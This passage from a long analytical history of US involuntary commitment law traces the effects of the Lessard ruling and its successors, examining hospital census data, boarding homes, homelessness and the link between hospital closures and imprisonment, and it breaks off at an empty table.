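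Kissinger did not portray Lessard as a sane woman whom the doctors had misjudged. When Banaszynski and two other editors discussed the article, one of them recalled Lessard's belief that Richard Nixon was out to get her, and described her as perfectly rational at other times. According to the article, Lessard also sought protection for herself at one point and could not get it.

The article paired her with a Milwaukee man named Richard Wilson. He had pulled a knife on his parents, and the police took him to the same complex, where doctors decided he was not an imminent danger and did not commit him. Some months later, in May 2011, he killed a member of his family with an ax. Kissinger told her interviewer that it would be "a stretch" to blame the *Lessard* decision, and the facts support her caution, because pulling the knife was clearly a recent overt act. The doctors failed to predict what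 he would do next, although a law that did not require imminent danger would have given them more room to keep him.

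## What the new commitment laws changed, 1973 to 1985

The Milwaukee federal court's ruling in *Lessard* bound only Wisconsin officials, but other states adopted much of it within a few years. By the end of the 1970s, according to Appelbaum, every state based commitment on dangerousness and used procedures resembling those of a criminal trial. *Lessard* sped up a change that had already begun. Congress had revised the District of Columbia's commitment law in 1964, and California had passed its own statute in 1967.

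Some legislatures modeled their new laws on the *Lessard* ruling. In other states, lawyers sued to force changes. *Effects of a New Involuntary Commitment Law* (1982), by Faulkner, Bloom and Kundahl-Stanley, describes one such suit in Arkansas, *Wessel v. Pryor*, a class action that patients' lawyers filed in July 1977. The judge found nothing unconstitutional in the wording of the state's statute, mainly because it hardly mentioned patients' rights, but he held that courts were applying it unconstitutionally. The attorney general then agreed on new rules with the American Civil Liberties Union and legal aid lawyers. These required courts to have clear and convincing evidence that a person was mentally ill and dangerous, "as evidenced by a recent overt act". The judge said the rules would last only until the legislature acted, and the governor signed a new law in April 1979.

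Few states went as far as the Milwaukee panel. The Treatment Advocacy Center notes that most rejected the right to silence, because the psychiatric interview was too important as evidence, and did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Many also kept a narrow form of *parens patriae*. Oregon's 1973 law covered people who could not provide for their basic needs. Arkansas let courts hold gravely disabled patients for 30 days, but allowed another 90 only for homicidal or suicidal patients. The legal scholar Alan Stone, cited in a critical 2015 National Review article, thought the ruling would virtually end involuntary confinement "if strictly followed", but hardly any state followed it that strictly.

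### Wisconsin's 1976 statute

Wisconsin's legislature took almost four years to respond. In July 1976, two months after the panel reinstated its judgment, Governor Patrick Lucey signed a thorough revision of Chapter 51, the state's mental health law. In his message to the legislature, printed in the Wisconsin State Assembly's *Journal of the Assembly* (1976), he praised the bill as progressive and explained why he had struck out parts of it.

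One of those parts would have required two witnesses to the dangerous behavior to sign affidavits whenever the police detained someone. Lucey objected that a suicide attempt may have no witnesses even when nobody doubts that it happened. The rule might well have prevented Lessard's own detention, since only one person seems to have seen her at the window. Lucey also removed a clause that would have made committed patients request a new examination on the same form used to petition for their commitment. Anyone signing that form alleged that the patient was ill and dangerous, but most patients seeking a new examination wanted to say the opposite.

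The message quotes the new test for emergency detention as a "substantial risk of physical harm" to the person or to others. Treffert (1999), in *The MacArthur Coercion Studies*, describes the only grounds for commitment as imminent physical danger to oneself or to others. The law also provided for prompt probable cause hearings, a fixed length of commitment and a search for less restrictive alternatives. At first it had no separate ground for people who could not look after themselves, a gap carried over from Sprecher's opinion. In *Memmel v. Mundy* (1977), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that poor people facing commitment had a constitutional right to a lawyer. The court relied entirely on federal decisions, according to *Right to counsel*, an online guide to such rulings.

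### Donaldson and Addington

The U.S. Supreme Court, which had twice returned *Lessard* without deciding whether it was right, set less demanding rules in two other cases.

Kenneth Donaldson spent almost fifteen years in a Florida state hospital after his father asked a court to examine his sanity. He was not dangerous and received no real treatment. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state may not confine, "without more," a nondangerous person who can survive safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing relatives or friends. The decision left open whether a state could hold such a person if it also treated him. It did not protect people who could not survive safely. In a footnote that Treffert often quotes, the Court said that a person may be helpless to avoid "the hazards of freedom".

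Many lawyers and doctors nevertheless took *Donaldson* to mean that the Constitution allows commitment only for dangerousness. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) still describes it that way. *Donaldson revisited* (1998) calls this a misreading and argues that the Court was deciding when a state must stop holding someone indefinitely, not when it may first commit him. The text of the opinion supports *Donaldson revisited*, but in the late 1970s a legislature that wanted to avoid being sued had good reason to assume that the Constitution required dangerousness.

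*Addington v. Texas*, decided in 1979, began when a mother asked a Texas court to commit her son, Frank, who had a long history of mental illness and had threatened her. He argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The justices unanimously disagreed and required clear and convincing evidence instead. They thought that a preponderance of the evidence was too little to justify taking away a person's liberty, but that psychiatry was too uncertain for a state ever to meet the criminal standard.

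Stanford University's *Landmark Case Summaries* (2013) puts that standard at roughly 75 percent certainty. At that threshold, a court treats a needless commitment as three times as bad as a harmful release, compared with nine times at 90 percent. *Addington* set only a minimum, so laws in eleven states requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt remained valid. Oregon had required such proof since 1973 but lowered its standard after the decision. Chief Justice Burger also wrote that the state has a legitimate interest, as *parens patriae*, in caring for people whose disorders leave them unable to care for themselves. Neither case required a recent overt act. States that kept *Lessard*'s stricter rules after 1979 therefore did so by choice.

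### What happened in Arkansas

The doctors and officials who helped draft the Arkansas law expected it to keep very sick people out of the hospital and send some of them to jail. They also expected that patients who were admitted would leave too early and soon return. Faulkner, then a deputy commissioner in the state's mental health system, and two colleagues compared admissions to the state hospital in the year before the rules changed with those in the two years after.

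| Arkansas State Hospital, July to June | 1977–78 | 1978–79 | 1979–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All admissions | 1,864 | 1,705 | 1,810 |
| On a doctor's written statement | 947 | 370 | 0 |
| Voluntary | 373 | 724 | 1,007 |
| Committed by a civil court | 349 | 363 | 317 |
| By new emergency and detention orders | 0 | 17 | 274 |
| Sent by a criminal court | 195 | 231 | 212 |
| Average stay of involuntary patients, in days | 31.8 | 36.1 | 45.6 |

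The old law let any doctor send a patient to the hospital with a written statement, and half of all patients arrived that way. When the new rules ended this practice, most of the same kinds of people seem to have come in as voluntary patients. In the last three months of 1978, the hospital admitted 154 people on doctors' statements and 114 as voluntary patients. In the next three months, it admitted 20 on doctors' statements and 221 as voluntary patients. Total admissions were 411 in each quarter.

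Many of the additional hundred or so people who signed themselves in were probably no more willing than the patients whom doctors had sent in 1977. Treffert points out that some patients sign in because someone has told them they will be committed if they don't. The form did give them a few rights they had lacked before, including the right to ask to leave.

The new law also created other ways to bring people in. In an emergency, police officers could take a person to the hospital first and file the court petition afterward. A judge who had received a petition could order the sheriff to take the person there before any hearing. By the spring of 1980 these routes accounted for 24 percent of admissions, and the voluntary share had begun to fall. If the police were arresting people whom doctors could no longer commit, the number of criminal court patients should have risen sharply, but it rose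 only from 195 to 212. Most patients did not return within the year. But Faulkner and colleagues had no figures on arrests, so they could not rule out a rise in the number of mentally ill people in jail.

Stays became longer, probably in part because the less disturbed patients had moved into the voluntary group, leaving the sickest as involuntary patients. But average stays also rose among voluntary patients, from 25.8 to 28.8 days. Excluding patients from the criminal courts, multiplying admissions by average stay gives about 50,900 days of care in 1977–78 and 55,900 two years later. The hospital therefore provided about 10 percent more days of care under a law that people had expected to empty it.

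Faulkner's group acknowledged that Arkansas was an easy case. Its state hospital was small and gave short-term care, its long-stay patients lived in another facility, and the state had a fairly good network of local clinics. A similar law could have had worse effects in a state with large hospitals and few clinics.

### Other states

Oregon's law was closer to *Lessard* than Arkansas's was, and for several years it required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. *The Dramatic Decline of Civil Commitment in Oregon, 1972 to 2020* (Hansen, Bloom and Blekic, 2022) reports that Oregon courts committed 1,168 people in 1972, the year before the new law, and 1,165 in 1983. Because the population had grown, the rate fell 18 percent, from 53.2 to 43.7 per 100,000. Two years of data cannot show what happened in between, and commitments may have dropped while the criminal standard was in force and recovered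 after *Addington*. Still, Oregon's commitment rate had fallen much less by 1983 than the number of patients in state hospitals nationally, which fell by more than half between 1972 and 1980 alone.

Researchers elsewhere reported larger but inconsistent effects. Faulkner and colleagues surveyed earlier studies and found that court hearings had decreased in Kansas and New York and that hospital stays had become much shorter in Massachusetts and North Carolina. In California, more mentally ill people were ending up in the criminal justice system. In Massachusetts, one state hospital received more patients from the criminal courts as involuntary civil admissions declined. *Civil Commitment in Dane County, Wisconsin*, which covers 1969 to 1984 in the county around Madison, found that the results of reform varied by year and by part of the commitment process. The study attributes these results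 largely to local services and to a change in who paid for them.

*Two decades of involuntary hospitalization legislation* (1984), the broadest comparison from the period, examined 13 changes in state law. Some restricted commitment, and others, mostly from the late 1970s, made it easier. In 10 of the 13, the percentage of admissions that were involuntary moved significantly in the direction the legislature wanted.

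This is good evidence that hospitals and courts did not simply ignore the statutes. But the percentage of involuntary admissions would also fall if hospitals kept admitting the same people and classified more of them as voluntary. In Arkansas the involuntary share, excluding criminal cases, fell from 78 percent to 37 percent in two years, while total admissions fell by only 3 percent. A researcher who had only the first figure would overestimate how much the new law had changed the hospital.

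### Appelbaum's argument

In *Almost a Revolution* (1994), Appelbaum concluded that the reforms had changed less than almost anyone predicted, whether they had hoped for more liberty or feared chaos. He argued that most people think it is common sense that someone who is very ill should get treatment, and that judges, lawyers, clinicians and families often set the law aside when it conflicts with this belief. In a similarly titled article, *Almost a revolution* (1997), he found signs of the same pattern in other countries and wrote that a law that conflicts with widely held moral sentiments is "molded in practice" to fit them.

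Arkansas fits this account well. Civil courts there committed about as many people each year after the change as before it, though they now had to hold more hearings and find stronger evidence. Faulkner and colleagues thought most judges were unlikely to change their minds about what kind of person belonged in a hospital. Treffert cites a later study of one judge whose decisions followed the *parens patriae* model more closely than the police power model. The judge also gave weight to whether the family wanted the patient committed.

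Other researchers had noticed that judges tend to accept what psychiatrists recommend. This could mean that hearings are a formality, but it could also result from how psychiatrists choose which cases to bring. *Process Analysis of Judges' Commitment Decisions*, a study of judges in Massachusetts, mentions that psychiatrists try to predict what a judge will do before they file a petition. If they drop the cases they expect to lose, a judge could apply the law strictly and still approve nearly every petition. The law would then affect decisions in the hospital before any hearing, and a study of courtrooms would miss that effect.

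Appelbaum is probably right about the typical case, in which a very disturbed person frightens his family and a judge can find something in the record to call dangerous. But courts sometimes applied the statute to the letter. In 1981 a Milwaukee court considered the case of a jailed man diagnosed with schizophrenia who would not eat, wash or speak. A jailer had seen him eating feces from a toilet. The public defender asked the doctor whether doing this once would invariably harm a person. The doctor said it would not, and the court dismissed the case because it found the man in no immediate danger. After two more arrests, the second for failing to pay a restaurant bill, a criminal court sent him to a state hospital. There he took the medication that had helped him before and recovered enough to leave.

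### "Dying with their rights on"

Treffert, who ran the state hospital at Winnebago, Wisconsin, began collecting such cases soon after the 1972 ruling. In a 1973 letter to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* he described three people in Wisconsin who died shortly after courts refused to commit them. By 1999 he had more than 200 cases from around the country.

The best known of them, a suicide pact in Michigan between Angela and Rene, which Angela survived, took place in November 1971, almost a year before *Lessard*. Two Wisconsin cases in his 1974 article are better evidence. In one, a 49-year-old woman with anorexia nervosa had lost a great deal of weight in a medical ward and insisted on going home. Her family and her doctor asked for psychiatric observation, but the judge decided that the danger to her was not immediate. She starved to death three weeks later. In the other,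 a 19-year-old student had taken a massive overdose and survived only because friends happened to visit her. She told everyone that she felt well. Lawyers advised her family that she would not qualify for commitment under the new test, so she left the hospital and hanged herself the next day.

Treffert reports that civil liberties lawyers and other critics called these stories "anecdotes", unusual cases that are poor evidence of how the law normally works. He replied that *Lessard* was also a single case from which a court had drawn sweeping conclusions. This doesn't answer the critics. One case can be enough to show that a procedure is unfair, because a judge can read the statute and see what it allows. But a list of deaths isn't enough to show that a law causes deaths. That requires knowing how many people the courts turned away and how many of them died, and how many similar patients died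 under the old law, including in the hospital or soon after leaving it. Treffert had none of these numbers. His critics apparently didn't have them either, and they could not say how many people the new law had saved from needless confinement.

The cases are more useful as evidence about the wording of the test. Because starvation is slow, a rule that requires immediate harm excludes a starving patient until she is close to death, and one such case is enough to show the defect. The student's case is harder to interpret because no judge heard it, and a judge might have found her dangerous. But *Lessard*'s strict rule on suicide attempts gave the lawyers reason to advise the family as they did. Treffert considered the old law far too broad and did not want to restore it. He conceded in 1974 that for every such death, a hospital had probably held someone else for years by mistake.

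He also cited one set of figures. Before the ruling, criminal courts sent about 200 people a year to three Wisconsin institutions for psychiatric observation, and in 1977 they sent 367. Treffert believed that the police were arresting sick people for vagrancy or shoplifting because they could no longer get them committed. This is plausible, and the Milwaukee man is an example, but 167 more people a year is a small number for a whole state's mental health system, and Treffert gives no comparison with states that had kept their old laws. According to Hansen and colleagues, Virginia Hiday concluded in a 1988 review of the research that the reforms had ended the old system's flagrant abuses without abandoning patients, and blamed homelessness and jailing on poverty and the lack of cheap housing.

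### How much of the decline was due to lawsuits

The Treatment Advocacy Center writes that *Lessard* "contributed heavily" to the emptying of the state hospitals, but nearly two-thirds of the fall in the hospital census between 1955 and 1980 came before the ruling. *Lessard* could explain at most the remaining 36 percent, about 154,000 patients. Its true share must be much lower, because Medicaid was still paying for nursing homes throughout these years.

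If the census had kept falling without the lawsuits by 6.6 percent a year, its average from 1965 to 1970, the 286,000 patients of October 1972 would have fallen to about 163,000 by the end of 1980. The actual number was 132,164. The difference of 31,000, about 7 percent of the total fall since 1955, is a rough estimate of the lawsuits' effect, though some of it must be due to SSI, which began paying discharged patients in 1974.

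This estimate could be too low, since hospitals tend to discharge the easiest patients first and the decline might have slowed on its own. If it had slowed to half its earlier pace, 3.3 percent a year, about 217,000 patients would have remained in 1980, and the lawsuits and SSI together would account for a fifth of the fall. A slowdown that sharp seems unlikely when the federal government was giving states a new reason to discharge people. Litigation therefore probably explains less than a tenth of the decline to 1980, and part of that was due to suits like *Wyatt*, which made it expensive to keep patients, rather than suits about commitment.

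The pace of the decline suggests the same conclusion. The census fell fastest between 1970 and 1975, by about 10.5 percent a year, when Wisconsin and Arkansas still had their old statutes. The decline slowed to about 7.3 percent a year in the next five years, as the new laws spread to the rest of the country.

The laws may have mattered more later, by making it harder for discharged patients to return. In 1977 a doctor in Arkansas could send a former patient back to the hospital with a signature. By 1980 the hospital could hold a patient who refused to sign in only if someone promptly filed a petition, and a court had to hear the case within days. Oregon's courts committed 1,165 people in 1983 and only 390 in 2020. Hansen and colleagues believe that Oregon's 1973 law probably began that decline, but they also attribute it to appeals court rulings that came to require something close to imminent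 death, and to a shrinking number of state hospital beds for civil patients.

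## Boarding homes and homelessness since the 1970s

Nursing homes took many of the elderly patients, but a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia was more likely to go to his parents, a boarding home or a cheap hotel. By the late 1970s he might never have had a long hospital stay, because hospitals discharged most patients within months and the new commitment laws made it harder to send them back.

Many families took in a sick son or daughter with little help. In 1979 a group of parents met in Madison, Wisconsin, and founded the National Alliance for the Mentally Ill, which became the main national organization of patients' relatives. Patients could live with their parents only as long as the parents could cope, and most could expect to outlive them.

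### Living on a disability check

A boarding home provided a bed, meals and some supervision in exchange for most of the resident's disability check. Rose (1979), in *Deciphering Deinstitutionalization*, estimated how much New York saved by moving patients into such homes. A patient in a state hospital there cost $13,835 a year in 1974. One who moved to an "adult home", a kind of large boarding home, received $386.70 a month in SSI, of which the state paid $219 and the federal government the rest. Rose added $531 a year for outpatient care and a deliberately generous $1,500 for other services. This brought the state's cost to just over $4,600 a year, about $9,000 less than hospital care.

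The SSI check was worth about $12.70 a day, a third of the daily cost of a hospital bed. It had to cover rent, food, staff and the owner's profit. Some owners bought failing hotels and motels and arranged with the state hospitals to take anyone the hospitals wanted to discharge. Reich and Siegal, two critics whom Rose quotes, called the results "unsupervised state hospitals". They described heavily drugged residents rocking back and forth in the lobby or staring at a television that was switched off. Younger residents had nobody to talk to because most of the others were over 65. If residents got worse and the state hospital would not take them back, owners often put them out on the street.

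California's boarding homes were much the same. Lamb and Goertzel, who studied former patients there in 1971, thought the homes resembled long-stay hospital wards and blamed the way the state paid for them. Owners received a fixed sum for each resident, so they preferred quiet people who stayed in their chairs. If a resident recovered enough to leave, the owner lost that payment. The business could be large and profitable. One chain ran 38 board-and-care homes in California and 25 elsewhere, along with 12 general hospitals, and had net revenue of $79.5 million in 1972.

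Many of these accounts probably overrepresent the worst homes, because they come from prosecutors, reporters and critics who went where there were complaints. But the low payments and lack of services affected good homes too. In 1974 an average of 6.5 percent of New York's mental health budgets went to aftercare, and at Pilgrim State, the largest hospital, the share was 1.1 percent. Nationally, about half of released patients were back in a hospital within a year.

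### Rose and Clarke

Rose, who taught social welfare at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, concluded that deinstitutionalization had become "the general abandonment of mentally disabled people". He argued that states had adopted it to save money, and that it had turned a public service into a source of private profit. He thought psychiatrists had gone along because they saw mental illness as a defect in the individual and gave little thought to housing or income. *Abandonment of Responsibility for the Seriously Mentally Ill* (Gruenberg and Archer, 1979), published in the same issue of the *Milbank Memorial Fund Quarterly*, opened with his charge.

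Gary Clarke, who directed a health policy project at George Washington University, answered Rose in that issue with *In defense of deinstitutionalization*. He accepted that some programs amounted to abandonment but thought Rose had the motives wrong. The early reformers wanted to get people out of terrible hospitals and had to work hard to persuade state budget offices that discharges would save money. Clarke also pointed out that federal rules, not state preferences, had favored private owners. Before 1976, a state that ran its own group homes generally gave up the residents' SSI checks.

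The two men were partly answering different questions about money. Clarke reported that state spending on mental hospitals rose from about $1.5 billion in 1965 to $4.3 billion in 1975, and he concluded that states had not saved money. Prices rose by about 70 percent in that decade, so the real increase was roughly two-thirds. His 1975 total probably includes institutions for people with intellectual disabilities, because dividing it by that year's 193,436 mental hospital patients gives about $22,000 each, nearly double GAO's average for the period.

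Rose was comparing actual spending with what the states would have spent if the patients had stayed. At GAO's average cost, the 475,202 patients of 1965 would have cost $5.3 billion a year by 1974, while the roughly 217,000 who remained cost about $2.4 billion. A state could therefore spend more than before and still save a lot. The difference of $2.9 billion overstates the saving because the hospitals had fixed costs. Clarke was also right that Rose's $9,000 a year left out Medicaid, to which every SSI recipient was entitled. GAO had reported a saving of $20,800 per person over ten years, or about $2,000 a year. Its study may have overstated the saving by excluding patients who went back to the hospital, but it also assumed better community services than most patients received, which would make the saving look smaller.

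It was harder to tell whether the patients were worse off. Rose wrote that he could find no evidence in the professional literature that they had benefited. Clarke replied that there was no solid evidence that discharge had harmed them more than staying would have. Some studies had found that patients functioned less well after leaving, but nobody had compared that decline with the decline that long hospital stays cause. Both claims could be true, because hardly anyone had followed similar patients in both settings.

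Clarke's best example was a program in St. Louis that moved long-term patients into supervised apartments around the city. Staff who had worked on the hospital's wards taught them to budget, cook, clean, ride the bus and eventually look for a job. Between 80 and 90 percent managed to live independently. The program may have chosen its patients carefully, so its success rate might not hold for all state hospital patients. Still, like Vermont's rehabilitation program twenty years earlier, it suggests that the boarding homes' failures were not inevitable. Few states paid for anything similar on a large scale.

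By 1991 even the reformers' defenders no longer disputed the main complaint, that appropriate services had not been delivered. The historian David Rothman, who had long served on the board of the Mental Health Law Project, wrote in The American Prospect that this failure was "hardly debatable".

### The gap between discharge and homelessness

In the early 1980s large numbers of people began sleeping in American streets, stations and shelters, many of them visibly psychotic. The dates do not fit well with the natural explanation, the emptying of the hospitals. The hospitals lost about 365,000 patients between 1955 and 1975 and only 61,000 in the next five years. A patient who left in 1972 and was on the street in 1983 must have had somewhere to live for most of those eleven years. Many of the patients who left in the 1960s were old and had died by 1983.

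On one account, discharged patients first lived in cheap, precarious housing and became homeless years later, when landlords sold the buildings. Most large cities had districts of single-room-occupancy hotels, which rented small rooms by the day or week, usually with a shared bathroom, and did not ask for references or a deposit. A disability check could cover the rent. Cities then cleared many of these districts for redevelopment, and owners, helped in New York by a tax break, converted other hotels into apartments. By an often-quoted estimate, the country lost about a million such rooms in the 1970s.

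The argument is plausible, but it explains only part of the problem. Much of the demolition also happened before 1980, so it too leaves a gap to explain, though a smaller one. Other things went wrong at about the same time. The recession of 1981–82 was the worst since the 1930s. Between 1981 and 1984, the Social Security Administration reviewed its disability rolls and cut off nearly half a million people before Congress changed the rules. The mentally ill were heavily overrepresented among them. Many people won their benefits back on appeal, but someone who paid for a room with a disability check could lose it long before the appeal succeeded.

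The timing objection also assumes that the homeless of the 1980s were the patients of the 1960s, but homeless people in the 1980s were typically in their thirties. Someone who was 35 in 1985 turned 20 in 1970, around the age when schizophrenia often begins, and by then hospitals seldom kept new patients for years. The large generation born after the Second World War reached that age between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, so the number of young people falling ill was growing just as long stays were disappearing. These people were never "deinstitutionalized", but many of them would have been in a state hospital in 1950.

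In *The Homeless* (1994), the sociologist Christopher Jencks estimated that the number of homeless people on a given night rose from a little over 100,000 in 1980 to about 400,000 in the late 1980s, well below the two or three million that some advocates claimed. He estimated that roughly a third had a severe mental illness. Jencks treated deinstitutionalization as a series of policies with different results. He argued that before 1975 most patients moved to places that could look after them tolerably well, such as nursing homes, but that after 1975 hospitals increasingly released people who had nowhere suitable to go. If he is right, the relatively small number of discharges after 1975 could have done more harm than the much larger number before.

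His estimates also put a rough upper limit on how many of the people whom the old system would have hospitalized were homeless. At the 1955 rate of hospitalization, state hospitals would have held about 767,000 patients in 1980 instead of 132,000, a difference of 635,000. His estimates imply about 133,000 severely ill homeless people, a third of 400,000. Even if all of them would once have been in a state hospital, they made up only about a fifth of the difference. Leaving out the elderly, who were about 30 percent of patients, raises the share to 30 percent. Most of those whom the old system would have confined were therefore living somewhere other than the street, though the boarding homes show that their housing could be very poor.

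### Hospital beds compared across cities

In a 2006 article in *Criminology*, the sociologist Fred Markowitz compared public psychiatric hospital capacity, homelessness, crime and arrests in 81 American cities. He was mainly interested in crime and arrests, but he treated homelessness as one way a shortage of beds might affect them. Cities with less hospital capacity tended to have more homelessness, and homelessness accounted for part of the link between beds and arrests.

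This is better evidence than a count of disturbed people in one shelter, because it compares places with many beds and places with few. But nobody assigned beds to cities at random. California, for example, emptied its hospitals early and also has very high rents, so a comparison that does not fully allow for rents could attribute homelessness to the loss of beds when high rents caused it. A state hospital may also serve many counties, which makes its capacity hard to assign to one city, and counts of homeless people are rough. With only 81 cities, a few unusual ones can affect the result. Markowitz's findings make it more likely that closing hospitals added to homelessness, but we cannot tell from them by how much.

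Gregg Colburn and Clayton Page Aldern argue in *Homelessness Is a Housing Problem* (2022) that rents explain why some cities have higher rates of homelessness than others. Seattle and San Francisco have several times as many homeless people per resident as Cleveland or Detroit. Mental illness doesn't explain the difference, because it isn't several times more common on the West Coast. Neither does poverty, since Detroit is far poorer than Seattle. High rents and low vacancy rates fit the pattern much more closely.

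Their argument is convincing about differences between cities. A factor about equally common everywhere cannot explain why Seattle differs from Detroit, but it can still matter a great deal in both. The argument also does not contradict Markowitz, who compared the supply of hospital beds rather than the number of people with an illness.

### Who loses a home, and how many do

Mental illness greatly raises a person's chance of becoming homeless. *Interventions for the unhoused individual with schizophrenia* cites a study by Lin and colleagues of 102,207 American veterans, in which 28.2 percent of those with schizophrenia experienced homelessness, compared with 7.2 percent of those without it. The article also reports that people with serious mental illness are 10 to 20 times as likely to experience homelessness as the general population. The veterans study offers a fairer comparison because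 it matched the two groups, and in its figures those with schizophrenia were about four times as likely to become homeless.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town can afford only the cheapest rooms, and 100 of them have schizophrenia. The town has 950 such rooms, so 50 people must go without. If people with schizophrenia are four times as likely as the others to go without a room, they will make up about 15 of the 50, or 31 percent of the homeless, though they are only 10 percent of the whole group. The shortage would leave 50 people homeless even if no one were ill, but a survey of the town's shelter would find a lot of psychosis, and a reporter might reasonably conclude that psychosis was the cause.

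| Change in the town | Homeless with schizophrenia | Other homeless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| The town loses 50 more rooms | 31 | 69 | 100 |
| Treatment removes the extra risk from schizophrenia | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| A hospital takes in 50 of the people with schizophrenia | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Losing 50 more rooms doubles the number of homeless people without making anyone sicker. Treatment that removed the extra risk would keep ten people with schizophrenia from becoming homeless, but ten others would become homeless instead, because the town would still be 50 rooms short. The hospital ends the shortage because it also houses people. Closing it again would make as many people homeless as demolishing 50 rooms, and most of them would never have been patients. A study that looks only for former patients in shelters would miss them.

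The example is too simple in at least two ways. The supply of rooms is not fixed, since families make space and builders respond to rents where the law lets them. And some people are too ill to keep a room even when one is available, because they stop paying the rent or frighten the other tenants. Cheap housing alone won't help them much. They need something closer to the St. Louis apartments, and a few may need a hospital.

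Estimates of how many homeless people have such illnesses depend on which illnesses are counted. *The prevalence of mental disorders among homeless people in high-income countries* (Gutwinski, Schreiter and colleagues, 2021) pooled 39 studies of about 8,000 people. About three-quarters had a current mental disorder, but the most common were alcohol problems, at 37 percent, and drug problems, at 22 percent. About 12 percent had schizophrenia or a related disorder. *The prevalence of schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders among homeless people* (Ayano, Tesfaw and Shumet, 2019), which included poorer countries, found rates of about 21 percent for all psychotic disorders and 10 percent for schizophrenia itself. American local counts usually put severe mental illness, a broader category, at around a fifth, though they often depend on what people tell a volunteer. The true figures are probably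 about 12 percent for schizophrenia and related disorders and somewhat over 20 percent for all severe mental illness. These rates are well below the popular impression but many times those among people with homes. Some illness, particularly depression and addiction, can also follow the loss of a home, so not all of it can be a cause of homelessness.

### The count in 2026

Every January, volunteers and local officials count the people in shelters or sleeping outside on a single night. The latest count, from January 2026, found nearly 700,000 people, 6.3 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to The Las Vegas Focal's *Federal Homelessness Count Falls 6.3% Nationwide, but Southern Nevada Sees 12% Rise* (2026). In a separate analysis, the National Alliance to End Homelessness put the drop at 49,000 people, the largest in one year since 2007 (Schwartz, *Nationwide Homeless Population Dropped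 6.7%*, 2026).

The previous count, in January 2025, was 745,652. Of these people, 266,320 were living on the street, according to a housing department statement reprinted in CC News' *HUD Releases 2025 Annual Homelessness Assessment Report to Congress* (2026). The total was 3.4 percent lower than in 2024, the first annual fall since 2016 (Gonzalez Rice and Calabro, *HUD 2025 Annual Homelessness Assessment Report Finds First Reduction in Overall Homelessness*, 2026). It was still more than 30 percent above the 2019 level, according to KFF's *Five Key Facts About People Experiencing Homelessness* (updated 2026).

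If 12 percent of the people in the latest homeless count have schizophrenia or a related disorder, they number about 84,000, or somewhat fewer because the count includes children. State hospitals held 36,542 patients of all kinds at the start of 2025.

The causes of the recent decline in homelessness are in dispute. The Trump administration, which in 2025 issued an executive order encouraging wider commitment of homeless people, credits border security and public safety. The Alliance credits calmer rental markets and homeless services. Mental illness can hardly explain why homelessness rose by a third in five years and then began to fall, because the share of Americans with schizophrenia did not follow the same pattern.

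The Alliance also found that chronic homelessness, which means long or repeated homelessness among people with a disability, stayed flat while the total fell. This would be expected if lower rents first help people whose main problem is money. The figures cover only one year, though, and some places showed the opposite pattern. In the county around Las Vegas, the total rose by 12 percent, to more than 8,800, while the number of chronically homeless people fell. Families and veterans accounted for the growth in demand for help there.

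## Jails and prisons: how much did the closures contribute?

State mental hospitals held 399,000 patients at the end of 1968 and 147,000 ten years later. Over the same period, the number of state prison inmates rose from 168,000 to 277,000. Steadman, Monahan and colleagues (1984) compared these counts in *The Impact of State Mental Hospital Deinstitutionalization on United States Prison Populations*. Many people have concluded from such figures that the country simply moved its mentally ill from one kind of institution to another. Sheriffs in several large cities say they now run the biggest mental hospital in the state.

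The claim that the closures contributed to the growth of jail and prison populations is partly true, but the evidence differs for the two. American jails are local lockups for people awaiting trial or serving short sentences, usually less than a year. Prisons hold people with longer sentences and account for most of the growth in the number of Americans behind bars.

### Penrose's inverse relationship

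The idea that prisons and asylums substitute for each other is older than deinstitutionalization. The British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose compared 18 European countries and found that those with fewer asylum patients tended to have more prisoners (Penrose, 1939, *Mental Disease and Crime*). Countries with more mental hospital beds also had fewer murders. He argued that a society could reduce serious crime and imprisonment by providing more beds.

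Later writers turned this into a hypothesis that every society confines a roughly constant number of people, so closing one kind of institution fills the other. Comparing countries at a single date is weak evidence for it, because a country might have many asylum patients and few prisoners for other reasons, such as its wealth or the habits of its police and doctors.

Blüml, Waldhör and colleagues (2015), in *Psychiatric Hospital Bed Numbers and Prison Population Sizes in 26 European Countries*, tracked both numbers from 1993 to 2011. The number of beds fell in all 26 countries, and the number of prisoners rose in most of them. But any two numbers that move steadily in opposite directions will correlate, whether or not one affects the other. After controlling for time, national income, inequality and unemployment, the researchers found no general relationship between beds and prisoners. Italy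 lost 88 percent of its psychiatric beds, and its prison population grew by 25 percent. Croatia lost 2 percent of its beds and its prison population doubled, while Estonia lost 71 percent and ended with fewer prisoners.

Other tests have given mixed results. Blüml and colleagues cite a study of six South American countries that found the pattern Penrose described, and a study of 158 countries that did not find it among the rich ones. In the United States, the yearly counts of patients and prisoners between 1968 and 1978 had a correlation of −0.87, which is very strong but has the same weakness as the European figures. Researchers had to look at who the prisoners were to find out whether patients had become prisoners.

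### Abramson and the arrests in California

In 1972 Marc Abramson, a psychiatrist in San Mateo County, California, published an article on what he called the criminalization of mentally disordered behavior. He reported that more disturbed people were entering the criminal justice system after the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act, California's restrictive commitment law, took effect. A police officer who expected the hospital to turn a man away or release him within days could arrest him for a minor offense, such as disturbing the peace, and be more confident that he would stay in custody.

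Abramson had observed one county for a short time, and his title called the change only a "possible side-effect" of the law. But his explanation is believable, and it fits the case of the Milwaukee man whom police arrested over a restaurant bill after a court had refused to commit him. It also applies to people who never lived in a state hospital. Police can arrest a 22-year-old in his first psychosis because doctors can no longer easily commit him, and no count of former patients will include him.

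### Prisoners' hospital records in 1968 and 1978

Henry Steadman, who had earlier followed the Baxstrom patients, led the first large test. Nobody had examined prisoners' mental health systematically before the hospitals emptied, so his team could not compare rates of illness. Instead, they drew random samples of men entering state prisons in six states in 1968 and 1978, 3,897 in all, and searched hospital records for any earlier stay in a state mental hospital. In Massachusetts, they searched the files of seventeen hospitals by hand.

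The "expected" column below shows how many former patients would have entered prison in 1978 if their share had stayed at its 1968 level while total admissions grew.

| State | Former patients among men entering prison, 1968 | 1978 | Expected number, 1978 | Actual number, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
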